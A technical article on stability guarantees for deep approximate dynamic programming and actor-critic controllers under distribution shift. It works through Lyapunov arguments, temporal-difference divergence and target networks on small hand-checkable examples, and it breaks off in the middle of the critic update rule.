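# Stability guarantees for deep approximate dynamic programming under distribution shift

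## What does it mean for a learning controller to be stable?

Approximate dynamic programming (ADP) is a family of reinforcement-learning methods for controlling physical systems, such as aircraft or robot arms, at the lowest total cost over time. Richard Bellman's dynamic programming solves such problems exactly, but it needs a model of the system, and the computation becomes unmanageable as the number of state variables grows. ADP replaces the exact solution with learned estimates. Some ADP controllers keep learning while they run. Deep ADP uses many-layered neural networks for at least one of the estimates.

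A controller that learns while it runs can crash the system it controls. Researchers therefore try to prove beforehand that the system will stay under control, most often with a Lyapunov function, a positive quantity similar to stored energy whose decrease forces the state towards its target. Such proofs rely on assumptions about which states the system visits, how it responds to commands and how well the networks can fit it. Distribution shift, a difference between the data used for training or analysis and the data the controller encounters, can break any of these assumptions. How much of the guarantee then remains depends on which kind of stability the proof established, since "stable" can refer to several quite different results.

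### A control problem small enough to solve by hand

Take a system with one state x, say an aircraft's deviation from level flight, and one control input u:

dx/dt = x + u

The deviation grows exponentially when u = 0. Let the running cost be 3x² + u², which penalizes both deviation and control effort. The value function V*(x) is the total future cost from state x under the best possible control.

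Suppose first that the controller acts once every h seconds. In one step the state moves from x to about x + h(x + u), at a cost of h(3x² + u²), and the best total from there on is the value of the new state. This gives the Bellman equation:

V*(x) = min over u of [ h(3x² + u²) + V*(x + h(x + u)) ]

Subtract V*(x) from both sides, divide by h and let h shrink to zero. The result is the continuous-time form, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation:

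0 = min over u of [ 3x² + u² + (dV*/dx)(x + u) ]

If V* has the form px², the minimum is at u = −px, and substituting that back gives p² − 2p − 3 = 0, whose positive root is p = 3. So V* = 3x², the optimal policy is u = −3x, and the controlled system is dx/dt = −2x.

Nonlinear systems rarely allow this. The general HJB equation is a nonlinear partial differential equation, and Vamvoudakis (2011), in *Online Learning Algorithms for Differential Dynamic Games and Optimal Control*, calls its solution "generally difficult or impossible" to find. Policy iteration is one way around this difficulty, and it alternates between computing the cost of the current policy and using that cost to improve the policy. In the small system, a policy u = −kx with k above 1 costs (3 + k²)/(2(k − 1)) times x². If we start with k = 2, the cost is 3.5x². The improvement step then gives u = −3.5x, which costs 3.05x²,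 and the next step gives u = −3.05x, whose cost is within a tenth of a percent of the optimum. The improvement step needs a finite cost to improve on, so the starting policy must be admissible, meaning that it stabilises the system at finite cost, which here requires k above 1.

### Actor, critic and identifier

Learning versions of this scheme usually have a critic, which approximates the value function, and an actor, which approximates the control policy. When no reliable model is available, they add an identifier, which learns the dynamics. *Lyapunov-based adaptive deep system identification for approximate dynamic programming* (Makumi, Patil and Dixon, 2025) uses all three for systems of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where the drift f is unknown and the control effectiveness g is known.

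In the small system each needs only one weight. Let the critic be cx², the actor u = −ax and the identifier mx, an estimate of the drift. The right values are c = 3, a = 3 and m = 1. Putting the three estimates into the HJB equation leaves a remainder, the Bellman error:

Bellman error = x² [ 3 + a² + 2c(m − a) ]

With the right values this is 3 + 9 − 12 = 0 at every state. The learner can compute the Bellman error without access to the true value function, which is why learning rules use it as their training signal. *Real-Time Learning for Suboptimal Control of Unknown Systems* (Makumi, 2024) describes it as a measure of suboptimality, but a zero Bellman error implies optimality only if the actor also minimises against the critic and the model is right. When a = 2, c = 3.5 and m = 1, for example, the error is also zero at every state, because the critic gives the exact cost of a policy that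 is not the best one.

The method is "approximate" because value functions in practice seldom have such a simple form. Makumi and colleagues write V* as a weighted sum of chosen basis functions plus an error term. The ideal weights are unknown. The error bound holds only on a compact set of states, called the operating region, and outside it the error may be of any size.

A controller described as "deep" may use a deep network for only one of its components. In Makumi and colleagues' design, that component is the identifier. In their first simulation, the identifier has seven hidden layers of seven neurons each, while the actor and critic use three quadratic terms in a two-dimensional state.

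### What a Lyapunov function can prove

A Lyapunov function is positive everywhere except at the target state, where it is zero. If it also falls along every trajectory, the target is asymptotically stable: a state that starts near enough to the target stays near it and converges to it. In optimal control, the optimal value function V* is such a function, so none has to be constructed separately. By the HJB equation, V* falls under the optimal policy at exactly the rate of the running cost, which in the small system makes dV*/dt = −12x². Vamvoudakis notes that the value function of any admissible policy has the same property.

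Convergence to the target itself is usually too much to ask of a learning controller, since approximation errors and disturbances keep pushing the state about. Add a disturbance d to the optimally controlled system, so that dx/dt = −2x + d, and suppose that |d| never exceeds √2, about 1.41. Take V = x²/2. Then

dV/dt = −2x² + xd ≤ −x² + d²/4 ≤ −2V + 0.5

where the middle step uses xd ≤ x² + d²/4. While V is above 0.25 the right-hand side is negative, so V has to fall. Solving the inequality gives

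V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(−2t) + 0.25(1 − e^(−2t))

In the limit, V is at most 0.25, so |x| is at most √0.5, or about 0.71. The bound is tight because a constant d = √2 holds the state at that distance. A state that starts at x = 4 is within 0.75 of the origin after about 2.8 seconds and stays there.

A learning controller is stable in the sense of uniform ultimate boundedness (UUB) if the state enters a ball of fixed size after a finite time, which may depend on the starting point, and stays there. The definition does not require the ball to be small.

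Most stability theorems for ADP are UUB results. For their identifier, Makumi and colleagues derive an inequality of the same form, dV/dt ≤ −αV + C, where V is now built from observer and weight errors. C combines the network's approximation error with a contribution from leakage, a term in the update rule that pulls the weights towards zero to keep them bounded. C would therefore remain even without outside disturbances.

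Input-to-state stability (ISS) is a more demanding property. The disturbed system above satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ |x(0)|e^(−2t) + ½ · (largest |d| so far)

so halving the disturbance halves the final error, and removing it brings the state to zero. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, gives the general definition: a term that depends on the starting state and dies out with time, plus a term that grows with the size of the input and vanishes when the input does. A system has this property exactly when it has an ISS-Lyapunov function, one whose rate of change is at most a negative term in the state plus a positive term in the input.

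Asymptotic stability without disturbances does not guarantee that the state stays bounded under a bounded disturbance. Sontag's counterexample is dx/dt = −arctan(x) + u. With u = 0, the state returns to zero from any starting point. But the magnitude of the restoring term never exceeds π/2, about 1.57, so a constant input of 2 drives the state to infinity. A controller that is stable without disturbances may therefore have no bound on its state under a modest persistent disturbance, such as the error of a learning controller's own networks.

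### Persistence of excitation

Whether the weights approach their ideal values depends on the data. Persistence of excitation is the condition that the data over every time window of some fixed length carry information about every direction in weight space. The regressor σ is the vector that multiplies the weight errors in the learning signal. For a critic, its entries are the rates at which the basis functions change along the trajectory. Vamvoudakis states the condition for a normalised regressor. There must be positive constants β₁, β₂ and T such that, for every starting time t,

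β₁I ≤ ∫ σ(τ)σ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≤ β₂I, with the integral running from t to t + T

where I is the identity matrix. The signal σ = (sin t, cos t) meets it. Over a window of length 2π the integral is π times the identity, whenever the window starts. The constant signal σ = (1, 1) fails: the data determine only the sum of the two weights, and a learner could raise one and lower the other by the same amount without any change in its error.

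A decaying signal such as e^(−t)(sin t, cos t) also fails. Each window carries some information, but later windows carry less and less, so no single β₁ works for all of them. This failure matters more in practice because good control produces decaying signals, and the better the control, the less the controller can learn from them. In the small system under the optimal policy, the critic's regressor is −4x², which vanishes as the state settles.

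The standard remedy is to disturb the system on purpose. Vamvoudakis tested an actor-critic learner on a linear three-state model of an F-16 aircraft, with known dynamics and a small probing noise on the control input. The weights converged after about 750 seconds, and at 800 seconds all six critic weights were within about 0.011 of the exact solution. Vamvoudakis then switched the noise off, and the states stayed close to zero. This works if the aircraft's dynamics stay the same, but without probing, a later change may not show up in the data.

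Makumi also notes that nobody can guarantee persistence of excitation in advance, that no analytical method yields the right probing signal for a nonlinear system, and that stability analyses leave the probing signal out. According to Makumi and colleagues, however, their identifier's errors remain UUB without persistent excitation because a leakage term supplies some of the missing decay, though a strong leakage gain also enlarges C and can worsen the estimates. Without persistent excitation, the weight errors stay bounded, but the data may not bring the weights close to their ideal values.

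### Bounded weights, a bounded state and a good policy

Calling a learning controller stable can involve three separate claims: that the weights stay bounded, that the physical state stays bounded, and that the policy stays near the optimum. The phrase "all signals are UUB" (uniformly ultimately bounded) doesn't necessarily mean that the controller works.

The first property, bounded weights, is the easiest to secure, because a designer can clip every weight to the interval from −10 to 10 whatever the system does. Suppose the identifier in the small system is stuck at m = −2, so that its model is stable without control. The actor and the critic then settle at a = c = √7 − 2, about 0.65, where the Bellman error computed with this model is zero at every state. All three weights are constant and well inside the interval, but the real system obeys dx/dt = x − 0.65x = 0.35x, so its deviation doubles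 about every two seconds. A working identifier with informative data would correct m, but the bound on the weights holds whether or not m is corrected.

A bounded state does not imply a good policy either. The policy u = −10x brings the deviation to zero faster than the optimal policy, but its cost is 5.7x², compared with the optimal 3x². An engineer who cared only about safety might accept the higher cost, but the theorem would then guarantee only that the policy is stable, not that it is optimal.

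Conversely, if the actor's output stays within e of the optimal control at every state, the small system obeys dx/dt = −2x plus an error of at most e, and |x| ends at or below e/2. If the error bound holds only on the operating region, this result is guaranteed only while the state stays inside that region.

Makumi and colleagues prove the three claims together for their actor-critic system. Their Lyapunov function adds the squared weight errors of the actor and the critic to V*, so one inequality bounds both the state and the weights, and the policy then converges to a neighbourhood of the optimal one. They derive the update laws from the same function. The width of the neighbourhood depends on constants such as the bound on the approximation error, which the designer must assume. If that bound is loose, the third claim may be formally true but give very little information about cost.

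### How an aircraft's data can shift

An aircraft with a learned controller can meet distribution shift in at least three ways, and each damages a different part of the proof.

The aircraft may enter a new flight condition, where the airframe and its equations are the same but the states are new. Suppose the drift in the small system is really x + x³/2, and all the data come from deviations of at most 0.2, where the cubic term adds no more than 2 percent. A learner would reasonably settle on u = −3x. The true controlled system is then dx/dt = −2x + x³/2, which converges from any deviation below 2 and diverges from any above it. If a gust pushes the deviation to 2.1, this controller cannot bring the aircraft back, even though the aircraft itself has not changed. The theorem of Makumi and colleagues does not cover that gust, because it guarantees that the state stays in the operating region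 only if it starts in a suitably small part of that region. In practice, whether a change counts as new states or new dynamics can depend on the model. A new altitude is a new state if the model includes altitude as a state variable, and otherwise looks like a change in the dynamics.

The aircraft may instead lose part of a control surface, so that the same command in the same state produces a different motion. If a control input has only 30 percent of its former effect, the old policy gives dx/dt = x − 0.9x = 0.1x, and the deviation grows. The best policy for the damaged system is about u = −7.1x, and V* rises from 3x² to about 23.6x², so the old critic is wrong even at states it fitted perfectly. Makumi warns that a changed environment can destabilise a system whose network was trained only offline, gives a vehicle crash as an example, and therefore argues for continuing to learn during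 operation.

Retraining the aircraft's network in flight also causes distribution shift. Makumi describes designs in which the output weights of a deep network adapt continuously while a separate process retrains the inner layers in batches on recorded data. The learner's estimates jump each time retrained layers replace the old ones. Suppose retraining changes the actor's gain from 3 to 0.5. The aircraft and its state are unchanged, but the controlled system switches from dx/dt = −2x to dx/dt = 0.5x, and later data come from a different policy. A Lyapunov function that includes half the squared weight error rises by about 3.1 at that instant, so a proof that relies on steady decrease has to account for the jump.

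## Why can a value network diverge when its data change?

A critic's weights can grow without limit just because the training data contain the states in the wrong proportions, even if the system is stable, its dynamics never change and the critic could represent the true value function exactly. Reinforcement-learning researchers have mostly studied this failure in discrete time and without a physical system attached, so their results concern the first of the three stability claims, that the weights stay bounded.

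### Learning from the critic's own estimates

In the discrete-time setting the system moves at each step from a state s to a next state s′ and yields a reward r. A discount factor γ, usually just below 1, shrinks a reward by one more factor of γ for each step of delay. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted total from s onwards, so it must equal the average of r + γV(s′). Temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects the critic by the amount by which one observed transition violates this equation:

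δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The TD error δ is the Bellman error measured on a single transition. If the critic is linear, V(s) = φ(s)ᵀw, with fixed features φ(s) and weights w, the update with step size α is

w ← w + α δ φ(s)

The target r + γV(s′) contains the critic's own estimate for the next state. Learning from such a target is called bootstrapping. It lets the learner update without waiting for the whole sum of rewards, and Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, note that it usually lowers the variance of the estimates. But every update changes the target. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces divergence to this, since bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise any fixed objective and so no error measure has to fall from one update to the next.

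Averaged over the data, and with a small step size, the weights follow

dw/dt = b − Aw, where A = E[φ(s)(φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ] and b = E[r φ(s)]

E averages over states in the proportions in which they occur in the data, and over the next states that the policy under evaluation would produce. Let w* solve Aw* = b, and let e = w − w* be the weight error. The obvious Lyapunov function is ½|e|², and its rate of change is −eᵀAe. Write ε = φ(s)ᵀe and ε′ = φ(s′)ᵀe for the resulting errors in value at the current and the next state. Because εε′ is at most (ε² + ε′²)/2,

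eᵀAe = E[ε²] − γE[εε′] ≥ (1 − γ/2)E[ε²] − (γ/2)E[ε′²]

When the data come from the policy's own stationary distribution (the long-run proportion of time it spends in each state), s′ has the same distribution as s, so the two averages are equal and the right-hand side becomes (1 − γ)E[ε²]. If the features are linearly independent on the visited states, this is positive for every nonzero e, so the squared weight error falls to zero. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits the positive definiteness of A to John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy, who published it in the 1990s.

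The step E[ε′²] = E[ε²] fails with any other data distribution. If the next states are ones where the value error is large and the data are sparse, the argument no longer guarantees that eᵀAe is positive. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) gives a sufficient condition for convergence, which is that γ times the root-mean-square value at the next states must stay below the root-mean-square value at the sampled states for every choice of weights. Earlier work had introduced this condition as a "low distribution shift" assumption.

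The on-policy theorem can be vacuous when the controller works well. Without probing noise, the small system under its optimal policy settles at x = 0, so its stationary distribution is that single point. The critic's feature x² is zero there, so A is also zero.

### Two states and one weight

Kang gives an example small enough to check by hand. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. The features are 1 and 2, so a single weight w gives V(1) = w and V(2) = 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is w = 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

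At w = 1, a transition from state 1 has an estimate of 1 and a target of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. The TD error is 0.98, so w rises by 0.98α. A transition from state 2 has an estimate of 2 and the same target, so its TD error is −0.02. Multiplying this error by the feature value of 2 gives a decrease in w of 0.04α. It therefore takes about 25 transitions from state 2 to undo one from state 1.

If a share p of the data comes from state 1, then b = 0 and

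A = p · 1 · (1 − 1.98) + (1 − p) · 2 · (2 − 1.98) = 0.04 − 1.02p

The weight follows w(t) = w(0)e^(−At), where one unit of t is 1/α updates. It converges to zero when p is below 0.04/1.02, about 3.9 percent, and grows exponentially when p is larger. The policy's own stationary distribution has p = 0 and A = 0.04. Kang puts 99 percent of the data on state 1, so p = 0.99 and A ≈ −0.97. The two cases have the same transitions, rewards, features and update rule, and differ only in the data distribution.

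An engineer could cross this threshold by accident. Suppose she collects data from test runs that each start in state 1 and end after n transitions, so that p = 1/n. The critic converges if the runs last 26 transitions but diverges if they last 25. The condition from Fellows and colleagues is somewhat stricter than necessary here, since it holds only up to p = 2.7 percent.

The threshold also depends heavily on the discount factor. Learning converges with up to 33 percent of the data from state 1 at γ = 0.9, but with only up to 0.4 percent at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.5 or below, it converges for every mixture that includes state 2. Control problems with long horizons need a discount factor near 1, where learning diverges most easily.

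In 1995, Leemon Baird published a counterexample in which Q-learning, a method for finding the optimal policy, diverges with linear features. Researchers now call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data (data collected under a different policy from the one being evaluated) the deadly triad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) points out that each of the three can be present to a greater or lesser degree. In the example, the threshold rises from 3.9 to 32 percent if the learner uses ten observed rewards before it bootstraps, and disappears if it uses 69 or more. However, the sampled rewards then depend on ten or 69 decisions by the policy that collected the data.

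Function approximation matters just as much. If each state has its own weight, as in a lookup table, A becomes a matrix with eigenvalues p and 0.01(1 − p), both positive for any p strictly between 0 and 1. The divergence came from using one weight for two states. *On the Divergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning without Local Clocks* (Antrobius and Zhang, 2026) gives the general result that discounted TD learning with a table is stable under any data distribution that reaches every state.

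Differential TD learning uses no discount and estimates the average reward per step alongside the values. Antrobius and Zhang construct a case in which it diverges even when the values are stored in a table. Earlier researchers had proved convergence if each state's step size shrinks with the number of visits to that state, or if the learning rate for the average reward is low enough relative to the one for the values. With an ordinary step size that depends only on time, the data distribution multiplies the learning matrix and can make a stable matrix unstable. Stability can disappear and then return as the relative learning rate increases. The data distribution is fixed in all these results.

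### From features to kernels

A deep network has no fixed features, so A changes as the weights change. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, therefore looked at how one update changes the values themselves. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. To first order in the step size, a Q-learning update gives

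new Q = Q + αKD(TQ − Q)

TQ is the bootstrapped target, and D is a diagonal matrix whose entries give the share of the data for each state-action pair. K is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for two pairs is the inner product of the gradients of their Q-values with respect to the weights, which measures how far an update at one pair moves the estimate at the other. Each part of the triad has its own term in the formula, with approximation in K, the data in D and bootstrapping in TQ. In the two-state system, K has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), so each update at state 1 moves the estimate for state 2 twice as far as it moves the estimate for state 1.

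For a constant, positive-definite K, Achiam and colleagues prove that the update shrinks the largest error in Q if two conditions hold for every pair i with data share ρᵢ:

αKᵢᵢρᵢ < 1 and (1 + γ) Σ |Kᵢⱼ|ρⱼ ≤ (1 − γ)Kᵢᵢρᵢ, with the sum over all j other than i

The first condition prevents overshooting. With γ = 0.99, the second requires a pair's own term to be at least 199 times the combined influence of all other pairs. No value of p satisfies this condition in the two-state system, even though learning converges there when p is below 3.9 percent. Achiam and colleagues call the condition "extremely restrictive" and doubt that it can explain why linear TD learning works as often as it does.

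For deep networks, the conditions can help diagnose divergence but cannot prove convergence, because K and D both change from one update to the next. Achiam and colleagues show that a sequence of different updates converges if all of them have the same fixed point and, from some step on, each is a contraction, but they acknowledge that the updates of practical networks are unlikely to be contractions. The kernel does explain a feedback loop. A network that generalises strongly raises its estimates at state-action pairs missing from the data, bootstrapping passes the increase to pairs that are in the data, and the next update raises the estimates at the missing pairs again.

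They also built an algorithm on this idea, which multiplies the TD errors in each batch by the inverse of the kernel matrix to cancel the spill-over. It needed a lot of computation, but without the usual stabilising techniques it trained stably on standard simulated-robot tasks and scored near or above the best methods of 2019.

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, turned the kernel into a test that can run during training. Offline reinforcement learning fits a policy to a fixed dataset, with no further contact with the system. The critic's targets use the actions it currently rates highest, and many of those never occur in the dataset. Yue and colleagues show that, while the preferred actions stay the same, each small gradient step multiplies the vector of TD errors by I + αM, where

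M = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X)

G(X, X) contains the kernel values between state-action pairs in the dataset, and G(X*, X) contains those between the pairs used in the targets and the pairs in the dataset. If M has an eigenvalue with positive real part, the errors compound. For a dataset from the two-state system, the only nonzero eigenvalue is (1.02p − 0.04) times the number of transitions, so this test gives the same result as checking the sign of A.

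Yue and colleagues trained three-layer networks on D4RL, a standard collection of offline control datasets, with a range of discount factors. They counted a run as divergent once its estimates passed one million, and in the runs they report, the divergent ones were those with a positive eigenvalue. They also trained a two-layer network with plain gradient descent, for which their theory predicts that the inverse of the error falls linearly. A line fitted to steps 450 to 500 reached zero at step 605, and when they continued training, the network's outputs became NaN (not a number) at that step. For a three-layer network trained with Adam, the optimiser most practitioners use, the theory predicts that the estimates grow with the cube of time, which also matched the experiments.

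These predictions are unusually precise for deep learning, but they depend on an assumption that Yue and colleagues observed and could not derive: after some point in training, both the direction of the kernel and the preferred actions settle. The experiments also left out target networks and policy constraints, which practical offline methods use. The dataset is also fixed, whereas a controller that adds new flight data to its buffer changes M as it learns, so a negative eigenvalue on the current data is weak evidence of stability on later data.

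A temporary change in the data can distort the weight for much longer than the change lasts. In the two-state system, the logarithm of the weight changes at rate −A, so only the time average of p matters in the long run. Ten time units at p = 50 percent multiply the weight by about 110, and undoing that takes nearly 120 time units at p = 0. A critic could therefore recover from short spells of bad data in theory and still give the actor absurd values for most of a flight.

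### Bounding the weights, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to clip the weights, or project them back into a ball, whenever they grow too large. In the two-state system at p = 50 percent, a weight clipped at ±10 ends up at 10 or −10, so the estimate for state 2 is 20 or −20, while the true value is 0.

Projecting the weights onto a small ball around their initial values also keeps a sufficiently wide network almost linear in its weights, so K hardly changes and a convergence proof for the linear case can carry over. The proof still requires A to be positive, which on-policy data ensure. With other data, the weights may move to the edge of the ball.

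A penalty on the size of the weights can change the sign of A itself. Ridge regularisation adds −ηw to the update, which is the leakage term of adaptive control under another name, and replaces A by A + ηI. How large must η be? For any features of length at most c,

eᵀ(A + ηI)e = E[ε² − γεε′] + η|e|² ≥ (η − γ²c²/4)|e|²

because ε² − γεε′ is never less than −γ²ε′²/4, and ε′² is at most c²|e|². If η exceeds γ²c²/4, the squared weight error falls under every data distribution, including ones that change over time, though a change also moves the point towards which the weights converge. In the two-state system c = 2 and the bound is 0.98, which is exactly what the worst case p = 1 requires.

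The bound also suggests why normalisation helps. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations to zero mean and unit variance at every input, so their length cannot grow with the size of the input. If the features that reach the last layer have length at most 1, a penalty of 0.25 is enough for any γ below 1. This calculation covers only the last layer and assumes the other layers are fixed. In the two-state system, scaling both features to 1 gives A = 0.01 for every p even without a penalty, but the critic then assigns both states the same value.

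For full networks, the evidence is mostly experimental. Yue and colleagues found that layer normalisation weakens the kernel's coupling between the data and distant inputs. In their tests, a critic with layer normalisation learned from 1 percent of a dataset's transitions, where earlier methods failed.

A penalty that makes learning stable may still leave the value estimates badly wrong. Suppose the two-state system instead has rewards of −0.98 in state 1 and 0.02 in state 2. The true values are then 1 and 2, which w = 1 represents exactly. With η = 1, learning converges under every data distribution, to w = A/(A + 1). On-policy data give w = 0.04 instead of 1. At p = 50 percent w converges to −0.89, and at 99 percent to about −32, so the critic's estimates are negative although the true values are positive. Checking only whether the weights have converged would not reveal these errors.

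### Target networks

Most deep reinforcement learning uses a target network, a copy of the critic that supplies the values in the bootstrapped target and that the learner updates only occasionally. Between updates the target is fixed, so training the critic is an ordinary regression problem.

A target network does not by itself remove the instability. In the two-state system with zero rewards, if the critic finishes its regression before each refresh, the refresh multiplies the weight by 0.99(4 − 2p)/(4 − 3p). This factor exceeds 1 when p is above 3.9 percent, the same threshold at which plain TD learning begins to diverge. Kang concludes more generally that a target network changes the path of learning but not the point it would converge to, and that learning may not converge if the regression-and-refresh cycle is not a contraction.

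Zhang and colleagues obtain convergence by adding a ridge penalty and a pair of projections that keep the target weights in a ball. The critic learns on a faster time scale than the target, so it tracks the solution of the penalised regression for the current target weights. The penalty makes this solution a contraction in those weights, so repeated target updates converge to a single point. The proof needs fixed, linearly independent features that are small relative to √η. This size condition has the same form as the bound on η above, but with an extra factor that can grow as data become scarcer at states the target policy visits.

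Zhang and colleagues also bound the distance between the converged critic and the true values. Plain TD solutions have no such bound when the data come from a very different policy. The bound is divided by the smallest share of the data that any state-action pair receives, raised to the power 2.5. If that share is 1 percent, this contributes a factor of 100,000. For policy evaluation, the proof assumes that one fixed policy collects the data. The Q-learning variants allow the data-collecting policy to change during learning, which is a step towards control, but the system's dynamics must still stay fixed.

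Fellows and colleagues do not assume linear features. They show that when data are sampled independently from a fixed distribution and step sizes shrink towards zero, stability depends only on the nonlinear counterpart of A, so periodic refreshes do not help where plain TD learning diverges. Practitioners rarely let step sizes shrink that way, and refreshes can help when step sizes stay above zero. With several weights, regression rescales each direction in weight space according to how well the data cover it, which plain TD learning does not do, and this can turn a divergent update into a convergent one. Fellows and colleagues claim that nonlinear critics trained on off-policy data are guaranteed to converge if the designer tunes the refresh interval and adds a suitable penalty. Nobody can readily check the Jacobian conditions behind this claim in a network with millions of weights, so the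 claim is mainly useful for explaining which settings matter.

### Descending a fixed objective

Gradient temporal-difference methods attack bootstrapping instead. The simplest version descends the fixed objective ½|b − Aw|², which gives

dw/dt = Aᵀ(b − Aw)

The objective is its own Lyapunov function and falls whatever the sign of A. The right-hand side multiplies two averages, and multiplying two estimates from the same transition would bias the result, so the learner keeps a second set of weights that tracks b − Aw. The convergence argument needs fixed features, a fixed data distribution and an invertible A. For the two-state system with zero rewards, the methods compare as follows:

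| Share of data from state 1 | Plain TD: A (diverges if negative) | Target network: factor per refresh | Gradient method: decay rate A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04 | 0.990 | 0.0016 |
| 3% | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | −0.06 | 1.017 | 0.004 |
| 50% | −0.47 | 1.19 | 0.22 |
| 99% | −0.97 | 1.94 | 0.94 |

The gradient method never diverges, but with on-policy data it is 25 times slower than plain TD learning, and it almost stops near the 3.9 percent threshold. This matters if a controller has to adapt as the aircraft changes.

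In a lecture note, Kang argues for abandoning bootstrapping and minimising the Bellman error directly, with a correction for the bias that comes from squaring a noisy sample. Kang applies this method to a related problem, recovering an expert's reward function from a fixed log of decisions. The method is guaranteed to converge on this fixed log provided that the network can represent the true value function and the training problem is well-conditioned.

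Chan, Leung and Bergstra (2024), in *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Image-Based Grasping with Scarce Demonstrations*, trained a value network on a real robot while its data changed. They removed the target network and penalised the squared inner product between the network's internal features at different states, to make the critic behave more like a lookup table. A robot arm with a suction gripper learned first from 50 human demonstrations and then from 200 of its own attempts, with each training batch drawn half from the demonstrations and half from the new attempts. It reached a success rate above 90 percent in under two hours. The methods they compared it with, including one with layer normalisation, had much lower success rates.

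The result is encouraging, but it rests on only one grasping task and three random seeds and has no convergence proof. On simulated tasks with only offline data, plain imitation of the demonstrations usually did better, for instance 82 percent against 7 percent on the hardest task with skilled demonstrators.

As of March 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) still listed the absence of global convergence guarantees outside lookup tables among the field's practical weaknesses. This is slightly too broad, since linear critics have the on-policy convergence theorem, but it is fair for deep critics trained on changing data.

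### A converged critic on a diverging aircraft

A convergence theorem for the critic does not bound the physical state, and discounting makes the gap wider. Take again the aircraft whose control input has lost 70 percent of its effect. Under the old policy u = −3x it obeys dx/dt = 0.1x, so its deviation grows, and the running cost 3x² + u² equals 12x². Discount future costs at a rate of 1 per second, which is about what γ = 0.99 means for a controller that acts a hundred times a second. The discounted total is then finite, because the discount outpaces the growth in cost:

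V(x) = 12x²/(1 − 0.2) = 15x²

A critic cx² trained by TD learning on short recorded runs follows dc/dt = (12 − 0.8c)E[x⁴]. The weight c converges to 15 from any starting value and under any data distribution that includes nonzero deviations. The weight stays bounded and the value estimate becomes exact at every state, but the aircraft's deviation from level flight still grows by 10 percent per second.

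If the actor were given the reduced effectiveness and improved its policy against this critic, it would output u = −4.5x, which gives dx/dt = −0.35x and brings the aircraft back. Whether this happens in time depends on how fast the critic learns, how fast the actor follows and how far the aircraft drifts meanwhile. Proving that the aircraft recovers in time requires a Lyapunov function that contains both the physical state and the weight errors.

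## How does a Lyapunov proof determine the updates of an actor and a critic?

A designer can choose the Lyapunov function first and derive the learning rules from it. The function contains the physical state and the errors in the critic's and the actor's weights. Its derivative along the trajectory is a sum of terms, some of which can make the function grow. The designer then picks update rules whose contributions cancel or outweigh those terms.

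Kyriakos Vamvoudakis and Frank Lewis used this approach in 2010 to train an actor and a critic at the same time. Ordinary policy iteration updates them in turn. When both change continuously, the critic estimates the cost of a policy that keeps changing, and the actor is updated using a critic that is still inaccurate. Their critic uses gradient descent on the squared Bellman error, but their actor update includes a product of actor and critic weights that does not follow from the optimal control problem alone. They added this term because they could not otherwise show that the Lyapunov function decreases. Makumi and colleagues still use it in their 2025 design, in which the actor and critic are linear in their weights and only the identifier is deep.

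### The Bellman error in terms of the weight errors

In the small system dx/dt = x + u, the critic is cx², the actor is u = −ax, and both weights should equal 3. Write c̃ = 3 − c and ã = 3 − a for the errors, and assume for now that the model is exact. The regressor is the rate at which the critic's feature x² changes, σ = 2(1 − a)x². The Bellman error then has two equivalent forms:

δ = x²[3 + a² + 2c(1 − a)] = −σc̃ + ã²x²

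The learner computes δ from the first form. The second form contains the unknown ideal weight, so it is useful only in the proof. With a = 2 and c = 3.5, the two parts of the second form are −x² and x². They cancel, so the Bellman error is zero even though the critic and the actor are both wrong.

With many features, c and a become vectors of weights, and w is the vector of ideal weights that both should match. The Bellman error becomes

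δ = −σᵀc̃ + ¼ãᵀGã + Δ

The matrix G(x) measures how strongly the actor's weights affect the motion, relative to the cost of control. In the small system, G(x) = 4x². Δ contains the errors that occur because the features cannot represent V* exactly.

The critic weights c and the actor weights a have the same ideal values, but the Bellman error is quadratic in the weights if the policy uses the critic's. With separate actor weights, the error is linear in c, so the critic can use least squares. Kamalapurkar, Walters and Dixon (2013), in *Concurrent learning-based approximate optimal regulation*, give this as one reason for using two sets of weights and the stability analysis as the other. Separate actor weights are convenient but not necessary, since *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Input-Constrained Control-Affine Nonlinear Systems* (2024) uses one set for both.

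An inexact model adds another term to the Bellman error. If the identifier estimates the small system's drift as mx instead of x, this term is −6(1 − m)x². For the identifier stuck at m = −2, it is −18x², and the contribution of the weight errors at a = c ≈ 0.65 cancels it exactly.

Kamalapurkar and colleagues keep this model-error term and include the model's errors in their Lyapunov function. Makumi and colleagues also compute the Bellman error with a learned model, but the formula they use in the proof omits this term. Since they bound the identifier's error separately, it looks possible to repair the proof by adding the missing term to the constant that remains at the end. The policy's final accuracy would then depend on the model's error as well as on the choice of features.

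### The critic update

The Lyapunov function that Makumi and colleagues use for the actor and critic is

L = V*(x) + ½c̃ᵀΓ⁻¹c̃ + ½ãᵀã

The first part measures the state and the other two measure the weight errors. Γ is a matrix of learning rates, which in the small system is a single positive number. In that system, the state's part changes at the rate

dV*/dt = −12x² + 6ãx²

The term −12x² is the negative of the running cost under the optimal policy. The actor's error ã adds the term 6ãx², which outweighs the first once ã exceeds 2. By then a is below 1 and the policy no longer stabilises the system. Because 6ãx² contains no critic weight, the actor's update has to deal with it.

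The critic follows

dc/dt = −k₁Γσδ/s − k₂Γ · (average of σᵢδᵢ/sᵢ), where s = 1 + νσᵀΓσ

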